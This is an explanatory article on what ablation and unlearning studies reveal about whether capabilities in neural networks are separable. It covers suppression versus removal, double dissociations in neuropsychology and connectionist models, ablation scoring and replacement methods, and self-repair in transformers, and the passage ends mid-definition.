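# What ablation and unlearning show about whether neural network capabilities are separable

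## What does it mean for two capabilities to be separable?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and its abilities come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions improve. In the process, the network learns to produce grammatical sentences, correct sums, working code and answers to medical questions. It is hard to tell from its outputs whether these abilities depend on different parts of the network or on the same parts, so researchers alter the network and observe what changes. In ablation, they disable part of a trained network by replacing its activations or weights. In unlearning, they train the network further so that it loses specified knowledge or skills and keeps the rest.

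Neurologists have reasoned this way about injured brains since the nineteenth century. But "separable" can mean several things. Someone who calls arithmetic and grammar separable in a language model may mean that one can fail without the other, that a developer could permanently remove one, or that a model could learn one without the other. Each claim needs its own evidence.

### The parts of a transformer

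Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes it through a stack of layers. The network computes these numbers, called activations, anew for each input. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same across inputs.

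A layer has two main components. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. In "The keys on the table are rusty", a head could carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time and contains the neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and adds its output to the list in a fixed pattern. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) examined three small models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion weights each, that had 939,008 feed-forward neurons in total. Some models have several feed-forward blocks per layer, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only a few of them.

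Researchers can replace the output of a neuron, a head or an expert with zero or another value while the model runs. They can also edit the weights, as *SCALPEL* (2026) does with small corrections to the weight matrices.

Researchers can ablate directions as well as individual neurons. If a layer has 4,000 neurons, each of its states is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. A direction at an angle to all the axes corresponds to a particular mixture of many neurons. A set of directions spans a subspace, which researchers ablate by removing the part of the activations that lies in it and leaving the rest. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) points out that a network in which no neuron specialises may still keep two computations apart, because they can occupy different subspaces while every neuron takes part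 in both. A failure to find specialised neurons therefore does not show that two capabilities are inseparable.

### Capability, score and tendency

A capability is harder to pin down than a neuron. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, follow the practice of psychological testing and treat it as a latent property: nobody observes it directly, but it explains and predicts success across tasks, and having more of it never hurts. In the standard model, the probability of success on test item i is

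P(success on i) = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))

where θ is the system's level of capability, bᵢ is the difficulty of the item, aᵢ is how sharply the item divides strong systems from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A test score, by contrast, depends on which items the test happens to contain. The same θ gives a high score on an easy test and a low score on a hard one.

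Scores also depend on how testers elicit a capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about a testing configuration. The audit cites 2024 work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the elicitation method made more difference than the model version on certain tasks.

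Performance also depends on propensity, the tendency to use a capability. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe a system that prefers red objects and has to choose the pot containing more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference produces the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, the same preference may do no harm. The system's ability to compare two numbers is the same in both cases. Ablation can mislead in a similar way, because damage that disrupts the format of a model's answers will lower its arithmetic score even if it can still add.

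*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two definitions of a capability. Under the behavioural definition, a model f has capability g over a set of inputs A if f reliably acts like g on those inputs (f|A ≈ g). Under the internal definition, a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, regardless of when or whether the neurons in that circuit are active. A model with a working addition circuit that never influences its answers can therefore add under the internal definition but not under the behavioural one. Anyone who distinguishes hiding a skill from removing it has to use the internal definition and treat test scores as evidence about which circuits the model contains.

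Separability also depends on how finely capabilities are divided. *Decodable But Not Detachable* looked for neurons in which a single domain accounted for more than 60% of the total. It found none in any of the three models when the domains were school subjects, but between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons qualified when the domains were languages and computer code. *SCALPEL*, working on 24 tasks in a model with 1 billion weights, lowered performance on every target except spatial reasoning, but targeting some tasks that involve a lot of text generation did more damage to the model's general text prediction. Whether capabilities are separable in a network therefore depends on which capabilities are meant.

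### Unlearning, suppression and removal

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an already trained network, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of data. Unlearning is commonly fine-tuning with two such sets. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. One method that Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested works by minimising

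Loss = −Loss(forget) + α · Loss(retain)

Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model towards worse predictions on the forget set. The other term trains it to keep predicting well on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two. At α = 0 the retain term drops out, so nothing in the objective protects the rest of the model.

The results of unlearning depend heavily on what goes into the forget set. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and Khatua (2026) tried to make models stop reproducing particular songs and books. Forget sets built by matching words or exact strings often gave weak results. A set chosen with the later evaluation in mind stopped the reproduction almost completely, but it also damaged content they had not meant to suppress. Such damage alone does not show that the targeted and damaged content share machinery, because a badly chosen forget set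 would also cause it.

If a model fails every question on a topic after unlearning, the capability may have been either suppressed or removed. A suppressed capability no longer shows in behaviour, but what supports it is still in the weights. Removal eliminates that support as well. Deeb and Roger define the removal of a fact precisely. For example, if unlearning has removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, the final weights would not be predictably different in a world where the other year was correct. In symbols, I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ now stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure, Y for the correct answer, and I for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

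Deeb and Roger's test works for facts that nobody could guess. They acknowledge that it does not transfer easily to a skill such as coding, because it needs pieces of knowledge that are independent of each other. For skills, it is more practical to compare the model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, uses the term "true forgetting" only when the two behave alike. It also describes a middle grade between true forgetting and suppression, in which the knowledge has become weaker inside the model but has not disappeared.

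All of these outcomes appear in a network small enough to inspect completely. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks to compress 16 input features into 4 internal numbers and then reconstruct them. With only 4 numbers, features have to share directions, and in one group of 30 networks they placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one axis. They measured how well the output for B distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score started at 0.853. Deleting B's direction lowered it to 0.499 but more than doubled the error on A. Training the output for B to stay near zero lowered the score to 0.504 and left A unchanged.

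That second result was only suppression, although it looks like a clean removal. When the experimenters restored a single number, the bias that sets the threshold for B's output, detection rose again to 0.820. This recovery depended on the encoder, the part of the network that forms the internal numbers, staying fixed. When the suppression training could also change the encoder at full speed, restoring the bias did not bring detection back (0.501), but flexible detectors could still find some trace of B.

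A network with 16 features is far simpler than a language model, but *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument about large models. It argues that what the output reveals depends on the decoder, the final stage that produces the words, while what the internal representations retain depends on the layers before it, so a change to one need not alter the other. Deeb and Roger also found, in experiments with real models, that most unlearned knowledge from pretraining (the original, large-scale training) could be recovered.

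### Four claims, with arithmetic and grammar

Suppose a researcher ablates a few hundred neurons, and the model then gets sums wrong but still writes grammatical sentences. This selective impairment supports only the weakest claim, that one task can suffer while another survives. It does not show that the tasks use different mechanisms, because both could depend on the same capability θ. In the formula for test success above, let sharpness be 1, and let the arithmetic items be hard (b = 2) and the grammar items easy (b = −2). If the ablation lowers θ from 3 to 1, success at arithmetic falls from 73% to 27%, while success at grammar falls only from 99% to 95%. The harder task fails first, and under these conditions no reduction in θ could impair grammar while sparing arithmetic.

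A stronger claim is that ablating a different set of neurons has the opposite effect, so that the model writes "the keys is" but still gets its sums right. Together, the two results form a double dissociation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, with reasoning about the physical world in place of arithmetic. One ablation caused errors of syntax and word form in text that was still largely well reasoned, and another caused wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The human evidence on numbers and language is less clear. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that about 30% of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers and an estimated 20–40% have trouble with language, and that earlier studies disagree about how far the two deficits depend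 on the same brain regions.

Even a perfect double dissociation would not show that arithmetic can be permanently removed from the model. The ablated neurons might only convert a finished sum into digits. In that case, the weights still contain nearly everything the model needs for addition, and a little fine-tuning could teach it to produce the digits another way. To support a claim of permanent removal, researchers have to measure how much training it takes to bring arithmetic back to a fixed level. The claim has good support if the ablated model needs about as much training as a comparable model that never learned arithmetic, and still performs well on grammar.

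The remaining claim is that the model could have learned grammar without learning arithmetic. Lasting removal of arithmetic from a trained model does not settle this, because a capability can be necessary during training and unnecessary afterwards. For example, some ability to count might help a network learn agreement between nouns and verbs but play no part in it later. Evidence for the claim would be that grammar develops equally well in a model trained from scratch on text without arithmetic and in one trained on everything.

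*DETER* (2026) describes this general kind of training, used to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1 billion weights. Filtering out medical documents and also training against medical knowledge during pretraining made that knowledge much harder to acquire later than filtering alone did, with limited loss of other capabilities. Leaving a capability out therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be hard to add later. Each of the four claims is more demanding than the one before, but a model can satisfy the last and still learn arithmetic from a modest amount of fine-tuning.

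### Why it matters

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so an employer has some reason to doubt a candidate's statistics if the candidate cannot add small numbers. The same inference may fail for an AI system if capabilities in a neural network are separable. Poor arithmetic would then be weak evidence about the system's skill at other tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Ablation can show that a damaged network can have a certain combination of strength and weakness, but this does not establish whether ordinary training produces that combination.

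The other practical question is whether developers can remove a dangerous skill and keep everything else. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt that unlearning can do this reliably. They argue that knowledge is typically localised, whereas capabilities emerge from combinations of many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost its skill at exploiting security flaws might rebuild it from basic programming concepts, which no developer wants to delete. They also expect unlearning to harm defensive uses, since a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities may be unable to recognise and avoid them. These are arguments about what could happen, and there are fewer measurements.

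How much separability a developer needs depends on who has access to the model. If outsiders can only send it questions, suppression may be enough if it withstands determined questioning. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the data and computing power can fine-tune the model, so protection depends on how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the capability. Deeb and Roger accept that full removal is more than safety strictly requires, but they still prefer it as a target because resistance to clever questioning is hard to assess and evaluators have tended to overestimate it.

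## What can a double dissociation prove?

When an injured patient performs far worse on one task than on another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a single dissociation. If another patient shows the opposite pattern, the two cases form a double dissociation. The traditional conclusion is that the tasks depend on separate components of the mind, often called modules, which injuries can damage independently. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) gives the classic example. Paul Broca's patients understood language fairly well but could not speak, while Carl Wernicke's patients could speak but understood little.

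*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes an example from memory research. In the 1960s, most psychologists believed that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. Patient HM fitted this view because, after surgeons removed tissue from both sides of his brain, he could still repeat six digits but could not retain new events, as if he had lost only the last stage of the chain. But after a head injury, patient KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he committed new material to long-term memory normally. Damage to a single chain could not explain this, and the evidence came to favour models with another route into long-term memory.

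Davies lists three assumptions behind comparisons between patients: that the mind is built from somewhat independent components, that injury can remove components but cannot add new ones, and that all healthy minds have the same basic architecture. Researchers who ablate neural networks can avoid the third by damaging two copies of the same network.

### Why a single dissociation is weaker

Many people can walk but not run. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, point out that running demands more of the same legs and lungs, so this does not mean that walking and running use different parts of the body. In the previous section's arithmetic and grammar example, the loss of one shared capability likewise caused the harder task to fail first.

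Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced double dissociation in 1955 to deal with this problem. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, impaired the ability to tell things apart by sight. Even if touch survived, sight might only be more vulnerable to the same damage. Teuber therefore wanted to find an injury elsewhere that impaired touch and spared sight. If sight were only more vulnerable, no such injury should exist, just as nobody should be able to run but not walk if running is just a more demanding use of the same body.

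This argument assumes that one task is harder than the other at every level of damage, which may be false. Suppose tasks A and B both depend on a single resource, and a healthy person has 100 units of it. A mildly injured patient has 80 units and a severely injured patient has 40.

| Patient | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild injury, 80 units left | 90 | 60 |
| Severe injury, 40 units left | 20 | 50 |

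The mildly injured patient is much better at A than at B, and the severely injured patient is much better at B than at A. The patients have different amounts of the same damage, even though their scores look like a double dissociation. As damage increases, performance on A stays high at first and then collapses, while performance on B declines slowly, so the two curves cross. In the logistic formula from the previous section, with units of resource in place of θ, task A's sharpness must be about nine times task B's to produce these scores, and the curves then cross at about 57 units. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice calls such a pattern a resource artefact.

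Researchers can detect the artefact by comparing the patients on each task instead of comparing the tasks within each patient. Here the mildly injured patient is better at both, scoring 90 against 20 on A and 60 against 50 on B. If the two scores on B were swapped, a single resource could not explain the results, assuming that more of it never worsens performance. The scores on A would imply that the mildly injured patient had more of the resource, but the scores on B would imply the opposite. Davies, following Shallice, treats this crossover between patients as the crucial requirement.

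Requiring each patient to be normal on one task and impaired on the other does not fully solve the problem. If the normal range for B starts at 85, a patient who scores 84 is classed as impaired and one who scores 86 as normal, but the difference may be measurement error.

### Opposite deficits in one reading network

Even a genuine crossover does not show that each task has its own module. In *Deep dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) trained a neural network to read 40 short words aloud. Each concrete word was paired with an abstract word that differed by one letter, such as ROPE and ROLE. The researchers described the words' meanings with 98 features, such as "hard" or "has duration". Concrete words averaged 18.2 features and abstract words 4.7.

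The network first converts the letters into a rough version of the word's meaning, by way of a layer of intermediate units. A loop between the meaning units and ten "clean-up" units then refines this version over several steps. A further set of connections turns the finished meaning into sounds. Before any damage, the network read all 40 words correctly. The experimenters then removed random connections at different places, with 50 separate lesions for each place and severity. Two of the average results were:

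| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

These results pass the crossover test, because the network read concrete words better after the damage to the letter connections and abstract words better after the damage to the clean-up connections. Bullinaria (2005) cites two similar human cases in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Patient PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while patient CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words.

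Yet the network has no module for either kind of word, since both use all the connections. Concrete words have many features that tend to occur together, so the clean-up loop can use some of them to correct others. Abstract words have fewer features, so the loop can correct less and they depend more on the first, rough version. Plaut (1995) examined this result in detail in *Double dissociation without modularity* and concluded that the specialisation behind the dissociation did not correspond in any obvious way to the network's structure.

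When Plaut and Shallice removed 20% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, accuracy was almost identical for concrete and abstract words, at 78.9% and 78.8%. Abstract words had a clear advantage only after severe damage. Lesions of the same size could also have different effects, and random damage to either pathway could produce either kind of deficit. Plaut therefore warned against relying on single cases.

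The double dissociation in this network reflects a real division of labour between forming a rough meaning and refining it. A researcher who saw only the reading scores would probably have inferred a division between concrete and abstract words instead.

### Small networks and distributed networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, damaged small networks trained on two tasks and asked whether the dissociations would carry over to more realistic networks. By 1995 they had concluded that the double dissociations resulted from the networks' small size. In one of their tests, a network had to copy eight binary digits, but flip the last three whenever the first four were all 0s or all 1s. This gives 224 patterns that follow the rule and 32 exceptions. In small networks, damage could impair either group selectively. In larger networks that spread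 the work over many units, the only dissociation left was one in which the exceptions failed first.

Bullinaria explains the effect of network size by how each output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. Suppose that two hidden units contribute +10 and −8 to an output, for a total of +2. Removing the first changes the total to −8 and reverses the answer. If a hundred units make small contributions instead, removing one barely changes the total. In Bullinaria's networks with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total, but with 100 hidden units very few were. He estimates that avoiding such artefacts can take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed to learn the task.

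Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks well below that size, with 16 hidden units each, on the same copying task and disabled one unit at a time. Disabling a unit did more damage to the exceptions for an average of 4.75 units per network, and more damage to the general rule for an average of 3.90. In one network they inspected closely, ten units each encoded a single input digit and three encoded the exceptions, so individual units were already working as small modules.

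The pattern that survives in large networks comes from training. Items that follow a common rule push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns them sooner and their outputs end up further from the threshold between right and wrong. It therefore takes more damage to make those outputs wrong.

Frequent practice has the same effect, which explains a result that seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. In 1993 Marchman published a model of the English past tense in which damage hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones. Her training data presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and could make either group more fragile by changing how often the irregular ones appeared.

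He also found an exception to the earlier conclusion. When irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as regular ones, light damage mostly affected the regular items and heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections both produced this pattern, but at different rates. By comparing the two methods at particular severities, he obtained a crossover in a fully distributed network. This required a careful balance, but such a balance may occur naturally, because rare irregular words tend to drop out of a language or become regular, leaving the frequent ones.

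Bullinaria argues that Plaut's result is consistent with all this, because Plaut damaged two places that contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and damage at each produces the single dissociation one would expect there. That leaves a dispute over whether to call the two places modules. Bullinaria suggests that the field would be less confused if researchers avoided the word.

The kind of damage can matter even more when it is present during learning. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained one past-tense network with each of two problems. With 80% of its connections missing from the start, the network learned 75% of regular forms and 22% of exceptions. When the training examples often omitted the regular ending, as if the learner had not heard it, the network learned 38% of regular forms and 97%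 of exceptions. Without either problem, it got every form right.

### Real modules, wrongly identified

Chater and Ganis raised a different objection, which applies even to systems that do have separate parts. They took a simple electronic memory circuit that performs two tasks. In repetition, the circuit copies each incoming symbol to its output. In rehearsal, it holds the last symbol and ignores later ones. They simulated 30 faults, such as a cut wire or a broken logic gate. Five faults abolished only repetition, nine abolished only rehearsal, and 16 abolished both.

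A neuropsychologist seeing these results would probably propose a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a switch between them. The real circuit has seven gates and none of those modules. If it divides at all, one half admits or blocks the input, and the other stores and outputs a value. Both tasks need both halves, since the circuit must admit a symbol before it can store it. The double dissociation is therefore evidence against the most accurate description of the circuit.

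The inference fails here because it depends on damage being a loss of capacity, and a broken gate may instead compute something else. With the faults that eliminated only repetition, the circuit worked until the first "b" arrived and then produced "b" forever. Two faults can leave a gate correct on the same share of its inputs and still affect the two tasks quite differently.

Medler and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a small network that classified logical arguments. Disabling one unit caused errors only on "if … then" problems. But when they inspected the unit, they found that it also responded to "not both" problems, so the ablation had shown only part of what it did.

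A double dissociation also doesn't measure how much of a system is separate. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, compares a person who is allergic to prawns but not peanuts with one who is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. Digesting the two foods uses nearly all the same machinery, and a small chemical difference produces the opposite reactions, so nobody concludes that people have two digestive systems. Two tasks could likewise use almost all the same parts of a network and still dissociate completely.

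### An inference to the best explanation

These counterexamples show that double dissociation is not the "conclusive proof" Teuber called it. Davies replies that cognitive neuropsychology never needed proof. Scientific evidence, including the reaction times used to study the mind, does not logically entail the theories that explain it. On his account, researchers infer separate components when these explain the patients' results better than the alternatives do. Neural network simulations are valuable because they supply more alternatives to compare.

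He expresses the effect of the evidence with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities. Let T₁ be the theory that one system performs both tasks, T₂ the theory that there are two systems, and DD the observed double dissociation:

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)]

The ratio in the first brackets measures how much the evidence changes the odds. For example, if other evidence favours one system by 4 to 1, but the double dissociation is ten times as likely if there are two systems as if there is one, the odds become 2.5 to 1 in favour of two. If the double dissociation were only twice as likely under two systems, one system would still be more likely.

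Simulations can help estimate these probabilities. Davies uses an experiment in which Plunkett and Bandelow trained a single network to form plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of the network's connections. By their strictest criterion, the spared task had to keep at least 95% of its original performance and the impaired task no more than 50%. Regular verbs were spared and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, and the reverse happened in one. Two copies drawn at random would therefore form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. Completing the comparison would require the same figure for a network with two separate routes.

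That tiny probability applies only to pairs drawn at random. Someone who searches all 13,720 copies will find a double dissociation, because the one reverse case forms one with each of the other 126. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 2000) describes such cases as the tails of a bell curve of performance. The same problem arises with patients, since the clearest dissociations become the best known. It would also affect anyone who tests thousands of ablations in a language model and reports the most striking pair.

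Research on reading offers an example of a double dissociation with competing explanations. Some patients read regular and invented words well but mispronounce exceptions such as "pint", while others read familiar words but not invented ones. In one theory, readers look up whole words by one route and apply spelling rules by another. A rival theory, based on trained neural networks, also has two routes, but the one that connects spelling directly to sound can learn exceptions too. Both theories can account for the double dissociation, so their supporters argue over other evidence, such as patients who have lost much of their knowledge of word meanings but still read exceptions normally.

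A single dissociation can sometimes be more informative than a double one. KF's results were powerful because the leading theory ruled them out. Chater is sceptical of double dissociation as a general principle, but agrees that a single dissociation can be strong evidence if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

### When the inference is strong

A double dissociation is most convincing when the system does one task better after injury A than after injury B, and another task better after B than after A, by more than measurement error could explain. Researchers can rule out many of the remaining alternative explanations by matching the tasks for difficulty and for how often the system practised them, and by applying the same kind of damage at several severities. Bullinaria reported this pattern in a distributed network, but it depended on unequal practice and on comparing different kinds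 of damage. Researchers also need to test the system at a known stage after the injury, because retraining can strengthen, weaken or reverse a dissociation.

Davies argues that a double dissociation is stronger evidence of separate systems when the two patients have injuries in different places. Teuber's definition required this, but cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the condition. If opposite deficits come from chance variation within one system, there is no particular reason for them to follow the site of the injury. Researchers can test this directly in artificial networks by making many random lesions at each site and reporting all the results. The relative frequency of the two deficits is also informative. Plunkett and Bandelow found a ratio of 126 to 1 in a single network, and argue that separate systems have no such built-in bias towards one deficit.

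The inference is stronger still if researchers build a plausible single-system model, damage it in the same way and fail to reproduce the results. Even then, they have good evidence only that the two sites have different functions and that each matters more to one of the tasks. Plaut and Shallice's network had no module for either kind of word, yet damage at known sites produced opposite deficits when averaged over many lesions.

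The score on the "spared" task helps distinguish these possibilities. In that network, the damage that "spared" concrete words still left almost half of them unreadable, which suggests that they used the damaged connections too. Disabling an entire site without lowering the score on the other task would be much better evidence that the site is dedicated to one task. To show that the tasks share little overall, researchers would also have to measure how much of the network each task can do without.

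## How is a capability ablated in a language model, and how can the method mislead?

Researchers can disable chosen neurons in a language model, restore them and try others on the same network, whereas neurologists have to study whatever injuries their patients have. The result depends on which of several hundred thousand neurons the researchers disable and what values they substitute for those neurons' outputs. The rest of the network can also compensate for the damage while it runs, so an important part may look unimportant.

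### The steps of an ablation study

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compared language with three kinds of reasoning, using 46 tasks built from minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two almost identical inputs with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Both inputs have the same format and nearly the same wording, so a neuron that responds differently to them probably has something to do with the answer.

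The researchers then scored every feed-forward neuron for each task and selected the top 0.1%. They replaced the activations of those neurons while the model worked on a different task, and measured how far accuracy fell. Pairing each of the 46 tasks with every other task gave 2,070 combinations of a task used to select neurons and a task used to test the model. If related tasks share neurons that other tasks do not use, replacing one task's neurons should lower accuracy on related tasks and have little effect on the rest.

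The 0.1% cut-off is arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds from 0.05% to 5%. In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) instead removed neurons from a language model with 7 billion weights until accuracy on the target text had fallen by 20%. They also tried target drops of 50% and 80% in an image classifier, and found the damage much less selective at 80%. A study that reports only one threshold may therefore make the network look more or less divided than it is.

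### Three ways to score a unit

Ablating every neuron separately would mean running the whole test hundreds of thousands of times, so researchers usually estimate each neuron's importance first and ablate only those that seem most important.

The simplest score compares a neuron's activity on two datasets. Pochinkov and colleagues used a ratio of this kind:

score = (mean |activation| on the target data) / (ε + mean |activation| on the reference data)

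The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean activity of 0.6 on biology texts and 0.2 on general text would score about 3. (The paper prints the fraction inverted, which would select the neurons least active on the target data, but this is presumably a mistake.) The score takes little compute and requires no correct answers. But it measures only a neuron's activity, and later layers may not use the neuron's output. When Pochinkov and colleagues selected neurons in the same way in an untrained network, the overlaps between the neurons selected for different topics correlated with those in the trained network. An untrained network has no capabilities, so part of the pattern must come from the data and the architecture.

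Attribution patching estimates a neuron's effect on the answer. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives each candidate a number called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. Let m be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would suit the other input in the pair. The score is then

score = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the neuron's activation on the original input, a′ is its activation on the other input, and ∂m/∂a is the gradient, the rate at which m changes as the activation changes. If the activation is 3 on one input and 1 on the other, and the gradient is 0.4, swapping the activation should change m by (1 − 3) × 0.4 = −0.8. The method runs the model once on each input and computes the gradients for all neurons in one backward pass.

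The estimate assumes that m changes linearly, which may be badly wrong for large changes. One refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared this refinement with a related method that assigns credit backwards through the layers. When both methods were used to find the attention heads and feed-forward blocks behind the same task, only 23% of the parts selected by either method were selected by both. The refined method's selections for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of scoring method could therefore affect which parts are selected more than the choice of task does.

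A third score measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight. It comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

Fᵢᵢ = E[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²]

Here θᵢ is one weight, p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to output y after input x, and E is the average over inputs and outputs. Changing a weight by a small amount δ shifts the model's predictions by roughly ½ Fᵢᵢ δ². Researchers can compute F on the target data and again on data for abilities they want to keep, then look for weights that matter much more for the target data. To score a whole neuron, they can add up its weights' values.

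Squaring removes the sign, so a weight that supports the correct answer can score as highly as one that works against it. The full matrix also has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries. Keeping only the diagonal makes the calculation possible but discards information about how weights interact.

### What to put in a unit's place

In zero ablation, researchers set the selected activations to zero. In mean ablation, they replace each activation with its average over a dataset, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computed from 20,000 samples for each position in the text. In resample ablation, they use the activation from another input chosen at random, and in counterfactual ablation, they use the activation from the other input in a minimal pair.

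The zero point of an activation is arbitrary, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes, so setting an activation to zero does not necessarily remove its signal. If a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, training has fitted the later layers to values in that range, and zero is an extreme input that they have never received. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that such a value can act as a strong signal. Zeroing a part that is irrelevant to the task could then disrupt later parts that the task depends on, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). In that paper's experiments, a reduced model needed more of its original components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

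Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the dataset and removes what varies. But the mean can be a value the activation never takes. If a neuron's activation is +5 for singular nouns and −5 for plural ones, and both are equally common, its mean is 0, which corresponds to neither. Mean ablation can also do significantly more damage than zeroing, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in networks that classify images.

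Counterfactual ablation replaces a neuron's activation with the value it takes on a similar input. It detects only neurons whose activations differ between the two inputs. A neuron that every addition problem needs may have the same activation for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so swapping it would change nothing. The method can also create combinations of activations that no real input produces, because some neurons respond to one sum and the rest to the other. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, regard this as a basic problem with ablation in general, since the model never encountered such states in training.

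Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. Let M be the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two inputs of a pair, and Δ the activation on the second input minus that on the first. Replacing the first activation with a value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(M − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the inputs, and −1 reverses it. The invented numbers below are for a neuron with a dataset mean of 4.5.

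| Replacement | Dose if the activations are 6 and 2 | Dose if the activations are 6 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −1 | −1 |
| Mean (4.5) | +0.25 | −2 |
| Zero | −2 | −11 |

With zero or mean ablation, the same replacement can be mild in one case and extreme in another, so researchers who compare two tasks may be disrupting the model by very different amounts without knowing it. They can check for this by repeating the experiment with other replacement values. The study of 46 tasks used counterfactual ablation and obtained similar results with zero and mean ablation.

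### Self-repair

Even with a well-chosen replacement, ablation can mislead if later parts of the network compensate for the loss. Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct word. If later layers restore 1.4 when researchers ablate the head, the logit falls by only 0.6, and the head looks much less important than it is in the intact model.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this compensation in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logits, so the researchers could calculate how much each layer directly added to the leading word's logit with everything else fixed. They compared this direct effect with the total effect of ablating the layer, which includes any resulting changes in later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total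 effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation should also disrupt the layers that depend on the missing output.

To find out why, the researchers ran 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. They replaced one layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts in turn, then recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the logit of the leading word also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of what the ablation removed.

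McGrath and colleagues also ruled out dropout as the explanation for this self-repair. Dropout is a training method that disables random units so that the network learns to work without them, and earlier researchers suspected it had produced the backup heads they saw in a smaller model. DeepMind trained its model without dropout, and the model still compensated for ablated components.

Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

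self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

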